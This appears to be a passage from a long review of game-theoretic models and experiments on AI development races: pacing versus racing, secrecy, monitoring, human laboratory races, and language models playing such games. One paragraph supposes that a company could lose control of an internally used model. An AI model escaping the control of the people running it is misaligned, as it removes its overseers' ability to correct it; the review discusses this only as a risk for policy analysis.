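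Real developers differ in size and reach. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers who race only against their neighbours on a network. On a grid, where everyone has four or eight neighbours, the results hardly changed. On networks where a few developers have many links and most have few, unsafe development became much rarer in races for a prize that could be won soon, although the dilemma zone did not disappear.

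Hubs take part in many races, so their payoffs add up and their neighbours copy them. In races for a near prize, hubs tended to be safe, and making some of them always choose safety led much of the population to do the same. In long races, one developer committed to safety at the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, though this sometimes prevented useful risk-taking.

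This effect almost disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links. It therefore depends on firms copying whoever has the largest total earnings, even if those earnings come from competing in more markets. It also helps little at the frontier of AI, where a few companies all compete with each other and none is a hub.

### Users who check and regulators who pay

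In these models, a safe product sells no better than an unsafe one unless someone exposes the difference. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a population of users who choose whether to adopt a developer's AI and how often to pay to check it. The paper defines trust as checking less often. Some users check every round and stop using a product they find unsafe. Others do the same until they see three safe rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time.

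In one set of simulations, being safe lowered a developer's payoff by 0.5 a round, a user's adoption added 4, and the penalty for being unsafe was only 0.1. When checking lowered a user's payoff only slightly, developers quickly became safe despite the weak penalty, because vigilant users abandoned an unsafe product after the first of ten rounds. When a check lowered the payoff by 0.5, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. Once developers were safe, users who never checked did best, and their growing number made it profitable to be unsafe again, just as unconditional cooperators undermine tit-for-tat. When a check lowered the payoff by 1, users stopped using AI and developers stayed unsafe.

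A penalty larger than the cost of safety makes widespread adoption of safe AI stable even if users stop checking. If the penalty is smaller and an unsafe product is still somewhat useful, the population can instead settle on unsafe AI that everyone uses. But Bashir and colleagues treat the penalty as fixed, which assumes that a regulator will always impose it.

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) adds regulators as a third population, alongside AI companies and users, and lets them decide whether to regulate at all. A penalty that seems sufficient has no effect if regulators find it too costly to enforce.

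### Imitation, invented numbers and a single winner

Like the tipping share, the two thresholds do not depend on having a large population of imitators. A developer that calculates its best choice without knowing what its rival will do would also switch to safety at 1 − 1/(3s). Imitation matters more for predicting how often developers will be safe. When Bashir and colleagues replaced it with learning from one's own experience, safe behavior persisted at higher checking costs. With frequent experimentation, 56% of developers were still safe when a check cost 2.

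The results also depend on which strategies a model includes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race. They also modelled a strategy that most earlier models omit, in which a developer starts unsafe and then copies its rival. This strategy became the most common in the model when risk was intermediate and success had a fairly strong influence on who copied whom. But the model fitted the players' behaviour best when that influence was weak and random changes of strategy were frequent.

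The values for speed, risk and prize are invented. Han concedes that the data needed to estimate risk and gain usually do not exist early in a technology's development. This is a problem because small differences in these values can reverse the policy conclusion. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues took from surveys, a race for a near prize falls in the dilemma zone if the speed advantage is 10%, which implies that regulation is needed. If the advantage is 50%, the model implies that unsafe developers should be left alone.

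The rule for awarding the prize is probably the most important assumption. In their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), who include several of the researchers behind these models, object that existing work concentrates on winner-takes-all races and arms races. They point out that open and proprietary AI models may coexist, with different prices and uses, and that laboratories can share safety tests. If developers split the prize in proportion to their speeds, an unsafe developer with s = 1.5 would get 60% of it against a safe rival. On whole-race totals, selection would then favour safety when the risk exceeds 18%, instead of 67%.

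The review describes AI development as often "winner-takes-most", so an even split may be too optimistic. But the original model treats AGI as the prize of a single race, although Han and colleagues themselves expected AGI to require solutions to several problems on different time scales. A developer that loses the race to solve one problem could still respond in the race to solve the next.

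## Racing and pacing when progress is gradual and rivals can watch each other

In a race of many steps, a company can watch its rivals and change pace at any time, instead of choosing only once between care and speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms in this position and ask when they would slow down without a treaty or a regulator. The paper was published in September 2026, the same month Amodei called for a slower pace.

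### A moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, moves forward at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can happen only while the frontier is past the threshold. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the frontier gets further ahead. Pacing means staying at the threshold by moving at speed g.

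If A is a firm's own capability and B its rival's, the firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA − βB), where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that advances one unit alone multiplies its profit by about 7.4 and cuts its rival's by about 63%. If both advance one unit, both profits grow by a factor of about 2.7. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is greater than β, so, leaving the danger aside, the firms always gain by advancing together.

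Firms discount future profits at a rate r. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits but causes them no other loss. A firm earns more when it leads, but neither firm can ever win outright.

### Two cutoffs for the risk

Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which an endless race from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. In one of their examples, the hazard starts at zero and reaches 3.2 after one unit of time, but the effective hazard is only 0.9. The firms discount the future steeply, so the safer early part of the race counts most.

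Suppose the firms are level and on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β until disaster strikes. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) and racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h), where h is the effective hazard. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if:

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth that both firms get from racing together. If the effective hazard is lower than this, pacing cannot last, because a firm that races gets at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does. It sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and it earns at least as much because its rival can never be further along.

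There is a higher cutoff for a firm that is ahead of a rival certain to keep racing. By slowing down to speed g, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its own profit. β does not matter here, because the rival advances at full speed either way. Racing from every position is an equilibrium only if:

h ≤ (1 − g)α

The paper's main theorem follows from these cutoffs. Racing from every position is an equilibrium only below the higher cutoff, and permanent pacing is an equilibrium only above the lower one, so both are equilibria between the two. In these equilibria, a firm's speed depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the threshold, and it must be the firm's best choice from any position the firms could be in.

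With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Suppose r = 3 and one firm is on the threshold, with its rival 0.1 behind. The leader can race at once or pace for 0.2 units of time until its rival catches up. The table shows the leader's payoff from each choice, per unit of its initial profit. Fudenberg and Koh give the leader's first two payoffs at a hazard of 0.9, and the other figures follow from their formulas.

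| Effective hazard | Race at once | Slow down, then both race | Slow down, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4348 | 0.3890 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.3219 | 0.3699 |

At 0.9, the leader gains by slowing down if the rival will pace once it has caught up, but loses if the rival will keep racing, as in the stag hunt again. At 1.2, even a short period of safety is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up, so it slows down whatever it expects the rival to do.

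At 0.3, the leader does best by racing, and two level firms would also both earn more by racing than by pacing, so the firms are in deadlock. The case for inevitability is strongest here. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and r + h is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in this example, firms starting level on the threshold race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which firms would carry out every threat they make). No promise or pattern of retaliation between the firms can therefore stop the race.

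The lower cutoff is also demanding. If racing made profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than pacing, the firms would pace only if the effective hazard was at least 0.2 a year. A constant hazard of 0.2 means about an 18% chance of disaster every year, whereas Roussel and colleagues put the risk of a whole race at 15%. The cutoff is so high because firms in the model lose only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

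### Safety progress, danger and patience

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.45 and g = 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Raising g to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing becomes an equilibrium and racing from every position no longer is. When the hazard rises with distance, faster safety progress also makes a race less dangerous, since the frontier pulls away more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under their assumptions, the effect on growth is at least as strong. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

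A higher hazard favours pacing because it increases the expected loss from racing. Patience makes no difference if the hazard is constant, but it matters if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages.

Safety research therefore favours pacing if it moves the threshold forward faster, but favours racing if it only makes it less dangerous to be beyond the threshold. In the example with g = 0.5, firms facing a constant hazard of 0.6 can avoid all risk by pacing permanently. If research reduces the hazard to 0.4, permanent pacing becomes impossible and the firms race until disaster strikes, after 2.5 units of time on average.

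In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a similar effect in a different model. Two states learn about a technology over time, and each can either deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or wait until it can deploy something safer. In one example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. If each attempt with the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster below about 17%, both states always use that version. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind waits, and above 20% there is one in which the leader waits too. Lowering the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% can therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Stafford and colleagues conclude that making the most dangerous version safer reliably reduces the overall risk only when states would deploy it anyway.

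Fiercer competition for customers makes pacing possible at a lower risk, though racing remains an equilibrium too. If β rises from 1 to 1.5 and the hazard is constant, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the higher one stays at 1.0. When progress mostly takes business from the rival, the firms gain little by advancing together, so they have less reason to accept the danger.

Pairs of firms with the same incentives can also end up pacing or racing depending on how close to safety they start. With a constant hazard of 0.9, firms that are level with each other but already beyond the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, they race forever, because they would give up growth during a pause while their existing systems remained dangerous.

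### How the threat of racing supports restraint

Pacing lasts in this model because if one firm speeds up, its rival races too. Fudenberg and Koh show this with the grim trigger, under which firms race forever after any departure from pacing. The threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, since racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. When firms can observe each other immediately, a firm that speeds up gains no head start and only sets off a joint race, so it has no reason to do so if joint pacing is worth more.

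Under these conditions, permanent pacing from the threshold is an equilibrium exactly when each firm values joint pacing at least as highly as joint racing at every level of capability still to come. If a certain future capability would make racing far more profitable, the firms would stop pacing when they reached it, even if pacing had worked well until then. The equilibrium condition does not depend on the exponential formula for profit.

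The folk theorem applies here too, so there can be many equilibria, and those that benefit the firms need not be safe. If the firms are patient enough, in some equilibria they take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Their cooperation then exposes everyone else to a disaster that pacing would have avoided.

### Hidden models and late discovery

Outsiders usually have not seen an AI company's newest model. In a second version of the game, Fudenberg and Koh therefore make a new capability visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed deployment lag. A firm can now race in secret for the length of the lag before its rival responds, which gives it a lead that the rival cannot close while both race.

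If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag. If it is at or above the higher cutoff, pacing can last however long the lag. If it is between the cutoffs and the hazard itself never reaches the higher one, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. The table applies their formula to a constant hazard, with g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability.

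| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

Secrecy can thus turn the firms' situation into a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 0.6 and a lag of 0.2, each firm gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.385 if both race, but a firm that secretly races while its rival paces gets 0.416. Each firm then has a reason to cheat even if it fully trusts the other. If the rival could see the cheating at once, the cheating firm would get only 0.385, so it would do better to keep pacing.

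Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This would help in the middle range, but not when both firms prefer to race, and it might not be enough when each expects the other to race. Joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium with any lag and at any level of risk, because a firm that slows down while its rival races regardless loses profit without making the frontier any safer.

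The assumption that a hidden model is harmless until release is doubtful. A company could lose control of a model that only its own staff use. It could also use the model to speed up its research, so a secret lead would grow faster than the formula allows. In that case, pacing would require even earlier disclosure.

### Slow news and doubts about the rival

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and examines what such an agreement would need. In the paper's model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

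If the firms see each other perfectly, they stop no later than the point where the danger outweighs what one firm could gain by continuing alone. Each is willing to stop there because it knows its rival will notice and stop too. If news travels slowly, the first firm to stop falls behind while its rival continues and the danger remains. If news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster is certain. With faster news, the race stops in every equilibrium, although each firm may hold out for a while, hoping the other will stop first.

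In their numerical example, endless racing is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach a rival. A racing pair would meet disaster after one unit on average, so even very slow monitoring is enough to rule out endless racing. This result depends heavily on the numbers they chose. Stopping together is worth about 8.5 times as much as racing forever, so stopping is worthwhile even when the rival will probably find out too late.

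Matters are worse if the rival might be a firm that will never stop. In the same example, suppose news takes two units of time on average. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, two rational firms become less likely to race forever as that chance rises, and at 50% the probability that they do is at most 4.4%.

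When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could make it harder for firms to stop together, although a large improvement would help. At about 8% trust, rational firms can agree to stop together if news of a rival's actions takes three units of time to arrive. If it takes one unit, they cannot, because the wait is short enough that each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes half a unit, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can count on a rational rival to follow quickly.

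### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), suggests that information is dangerous in itself. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level.

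Two other quantities determine the risk. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. Enmity is the share of a team's payoff that it loses if someone else wins safely. When enmity is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. For two such teams, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

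| Range of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. If the capability gap is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win. If it is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the greatest risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Lower enmity can make this second case the more dangerous one. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both.

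*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the best score always wins. It adds a parameter called decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead affects the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more and cutting corners helps less. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, but those who learn that they are close take more risks. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

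Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of research and to rise as the route to success becomes clear. Openness would then be most useful early and could become dangerous near the end. They cite the missile race of the 1950s as an example of harmful secrecy, when the United States wrongly believed that it was behind and built missiles in a hurry. The case fits the model, but they chose it as an illustration, so it does not test the prediction.

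The conflict with Fudenberg and Koh comes from two assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that each team chooses its level of safety once, and that one team then wins. A team that learns its rival's strength can use that knowledge only to decide how much risk to take, because it has no later chance to reward caution or respond to recklessness. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can respond to each other and no lead is final. A firm can use the same information to check whether its rival is keeping to the slower pace, and restraint is worthwhile because the rival can respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role where agreements are possible.

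Inspectors could confirm that a company is keeping within an agreed limit without revealing how far it could go if it tried. This would support restraint while giving away less about who could win an all-out race. In practice, it is hard to check compliance without revealing capability, because testing a company's best model shows both how fast the company has been moving and how strong it is.

A race can also be more dangerous when one state is somewhat behind than when the two are level. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, states can wait for safer technology, and two level states may both do so because each has a fair chance of winning later. A state that is somewhat behind and hates to lose may gamble on the technology it already has, while one that is far behind gives up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible remedy, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard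 agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the prize is large, it works only for some sizes of gap.

### More firms, unclear dangers and other complications

Restraint becomes harder with more than two firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher chance of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning appears in Tan's model. In the 2026 paper's model, though,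 a firm can sometimes make the whole race safer by credibly committing to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down too.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their result for perfect visibility extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it. Trust is harder to sustain with more rivals. If a firm is 90% sure it can trust each of four rivals, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be only 66% sure it can trust all four.

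The safety threshold in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* moves forward at a fixed speed, g, whatever the firms do. But AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. If the results protect everyone, each company has a motive to leave the work to others, and g would be lower than all of them would like. Safety researchers may also need access to frontier models, in which case a pause could slow them down. But if a company that stops racing moves the freed people and computers to safety work, g rises and pacing becomes easier to sustain.

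The firms also know where the threshold is and agree on the hazard beyond it. Suppose, with the numbers used above, that one firm puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The optimistic firm values racing together at 0.417 and pacing together at 0.400, so it will race. The more worried firm cannot deter it by threatening to race too. If neither firm knows where the threshold is, both might believe they are pacing safely when they have already passed it.

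Even the finding that danger encourages restraint depends on whether a pause removes the danger. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, a dangerous technology leaves a permanent hazard after development stops. A firm then stops only if the growth of the hazard, divided by the sum of r and the current hazard, is at least as large as the growth in profit from continuing. Suppose r is 0.1 and each small step forward increases profit at a rate of 0.3 and the hazard at a rate of 0.1. At a current hazard of 0.1, the ratio is 0.5, which exceeds 0.3, so the firm stops. At a current hazard of 0.9, the ratio is only 0.1, so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this the "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that already expects disaster has little future profit to protect.

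The case for pacing depends just as much on there being no final winner. If a lead of 0.2 were enough to shut the rival out for good, and g were 0.5, a firm could win in secret whenever the lag was longer than 0.4. Only the danger of disaster could then deter it from cheating, because retaliation would come too late.

Firms in these models pursue profit and calculate correctly. Leaders who care about the public would pace at a lower risk than the formulas require, while leaders who want superintelligence whatever the risk would behave like the rival that never stops. Firms that imitate successful competitors, as in the evolutionary models, would ignore the hazard until a disaster happened.

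## What people do in laboratory races and repeated dilemmas

Theory alone does not settle whether people will cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Experimenters have paid people to play such games since the 1970s. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In most of the experiments, a random draw after each round decided whether the same two players would play another round. When their match ended, each player began a new one, usually with a different partner.

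### Cooperation and the chance of another round

The table gives Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a match. The estimates apply to payoffs such as T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, for which the grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 33%.

| Match | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
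| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to how long a partnership is likely to last. Going from the shortest expected length to the longest raises their cooperation by about 14 percentage points, compared with 61 points among people playing their fifteenth match. With practice, players learn to defect when the partnership will probably end soon and to cooperate when it will probably last.

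In the row for the first match, about half the players cooperate whether or not cooperation is an equilibrium. That row may be the better guide to how governments and companies will behave, because they will not get fourteen practice races before the race to superintelligence.

### Doubt about the partner

By the seventh match, 49% of players cooperated in the first round when the rules made cooperation an equilibrium, compared with 14% when they did not. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier experiment by the same researchers that is part of the pool, cooperation also fell to low levels with experience wherever it could not be an equilibrium. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but 49% is low given that every player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

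The equilibrium condition assumes that a player is certain of meeting a partner who will cooperate. A player who is unsure needs a minimum level of confidence that the partner will cooperate before doing the same. This minimum is given by the formula for the tipping share in a stag hunt, except that R − T is replaced by w(R − P)/(1 − w) − (T − R), the gain from cooperating rather than defecting at once when the partner uses the grim trigger. Cooperation is risk-dominant if the required confidence is below 50%.

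With the payoffs used for the table, the required confidence is exactly 50% when w is 50%, and experienced players cooperate 50% of the time. When w is 89.5%, the required confidence is about 6%, and they cooperate 81% of the time. Across the whole pool, 56% of players cooperated in the seventh match when cooperation was risk-dominant, and 16% when it was not. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in games with no second round.

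Even when cooperation is risk dominant, many players may defect. Two of the experiments had the same 87.5% chance of another round and fairly similar temptations to defect. In one, cooperating was worthwhile if a player was at least 5% confident that the partner would cooperate, and 86% of players cooperated. In the other, players lost much more when exploited, which raised the required confidence to 35%, and only about a third cooperated.

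In the two-player AI game, a joint pause can likewise be an equilibrium without being risk-dominant, for instance at a 14% risk of losing control if D = 9W. If people treat that game as they treat repeated dilemmas, most would race in such cases, even though both sides would prefer a joint pause. This extrapolates from one kind of game to another, but it suggests that governments might not keep a treaty even if keeping it is an equilibrium.

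Luck also affects whether people cooperate. They were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a match if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely if their previous match had lasted 15 rounds rather than five. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that when players' beliefs start near the threshold, early experiences could lead them to very different habits.

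Most players also made their cooperation conditional. In 15 of 17 treatments for which researchers had identified strategies, most players used permanent defection, the grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperation was rare in nearly all of them, and so was win-stay, lose-shift, despite its success in evolutionary simulations.

### A laboratory AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online to play a version of the evolutionary race model with the same payoffs per round. Participants were matched in pairs and played as two companies competing for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

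In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who were level got 50 each. Only a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points earned along the way. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

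The first three payoff columns below follow from these rules for a nine-round race. The last column shows how often the 338 participants in the main analysis chose unsafe development after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
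| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions. People would be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk, which a choice among six gambles measured beforehand, would predict how often they were unsafe. Both predictions failed. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, after the first results had departed from their model. Unsafe choices were significantly more common there, though not by much. (A caption in the paper gives this difference the wrong way round.)

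People were unsafe more than half the time even when mutual recklessness would have lost them nearly everything. The payoffs may explain part of this. One unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who is always safe, and in a nine-round race it adds at most 10 percentage points of risk, so the temptation to edge ahead was almost as strong at 90% risk as at 10%.

### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions were refuted, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. In a regression without interactions between variables, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. In the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the association was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

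The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, is weaker. Four of the main regressions include the players' positions in the race, but in only one did being behind significantly increase unsafe play (p = 0.048), and only when both players had just been safe. For players who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. People who opened with an unsafe move also tended to be unsafe later, but this association weakened to marginal significance in the fullest regression.

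These findings were exploratory, and testing enough combinations of variables will produce some statistically significant results by chance. The copying result is the most believable because it fits how people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Copying could also support restraint, since a player who copies a rival's moves will copy the safe ones as well as the unsafe ones.

An evolutionary model built to interpret the results has four strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, open safe and then copy the rival, and open unsafe and then copy the rival. When selection strongly favours successful strategies, the most common one is always unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, copying after an unsafe opening at 60%, and copying after a safe opening at 90%. The model predicts 99% unsafe play at 10% risk and 98% at 60%, where players who all open unsafe and then copy each other stay unsafe throughout.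 At 90% risk, it predicts 2%.

The participants showed no such collapse at 90%. The model comes closer to their behaviour only with much more randomness. The researchers designed the model after seeing the data, so this fit offers a possible explanation but is not an independent test.

The experiment also had no treatment without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. The whole prize was £2. Participants were individuals with two minutes for each decision, whereas a company has a board, lawyers, regulators and employees who can object, and its managers can talk to their competitors. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. If it had destroyed both players' earnings, they would have had more reason to want joint restraint, but being careful alone would have protected a player less. The results are reasonable evidence that ordinary people will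 take large private risks to win a short race and that they watch what the other side does, but they provide little evidence of how governments would handle a danger to everyone.

### Language models in the same race

Researchers now run these games with language models as players too, which is much cheaper than paying people. Pham and colleagues put seven models through the two-player race and compared 60 players per model with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time on average. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

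GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but the model played differently. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a person's next move but hardly predicted GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its choices fit the payoffs for mutual play much better than the human choices do. People also varied far more than the copies of any one model.

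Describing a company's executive in the prompt as very tolerant of risk, instead of very averse to it, raised unsafe play by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An experimenter can therefore make a simulated laboratory reckless or careful by changing the prompt. Among people, measured risk tolerance had practically no relation to unsafe play.

Pham and colleagues checked whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but a plausible sequence of moves doesn't prove that a model understood the race.

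The researchers also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model became steadily less safe as players were added, but there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

Other experiments give more reasons not to treat models as substitutes for people. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, the models behaved the same whether they had fixed neighbours or met at random, although fixed neighbours can help people to cooperate. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that models did well in games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma but poorly in games where players had to coordinate.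 Han and colleagues point out in their review of social physics that a machine can behave like a person without reaching its decisions in the same way. They propose simulations of AI developers as a subject for future research, which seems right, since experiments on models so far add almost nothing to the evidence about human institutions.

### Rules and selection among AI agents

The experiments are more informative about AI agents, which may come to negotiate and trade for their owners. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. Without added rules, the five newer models defected nearly every time, which was usually the correct choice given that instruction. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

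The researchers then added rules that kept the original choices available. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round. In another, they changed partners but could see each partner's record. In a third, players could let a mediator move for them, under a published plan that could make cooperation depend on how many others also used the mediator. In the last, players could sign contracts that attached payments to particular moves. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues applied the replicator dynamics, so models with higher payoffs became more common.

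| Added rule | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Records of partners' past moves | 32% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection made the outcome slightly worse without added rules and almost perfectly cooperative with suitable ones. This shows that competitive pressure can favour cooperation or defection, depending on the game. However, the software carried out every contract and every mediator's plan automatically. Rival states have no such enforcer, and they may not be able to repeat a decisive race.

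The models also differed from people in how they responded to repetition. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made little difference to the models, although it lowers the confidence a player needs in its partner to justify cooperating from 43% to 11%. In the human experiments, such a change usually goes with much more cooperation.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four language models each write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies then competed in simulated populations of 12 agents until one type took over. When the three types started out equally common and agents made no errors in their moves, the cooperative type took over more often than either of the others for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

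This changed when runs began with eight aggressive agents and each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake. Aggression then took over in 52% to 77% of runs. The highest figure, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is only 10 points above the 67% of runs that aggressive agents would have won by chance, given their share of the starting population. The mistakes mainly removed the cooperative strategies' earlier advantage. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) used a different design, with seven tournaments and almost 32,000 decisions. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, it found a similar difference between developers, with Google's models more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative.

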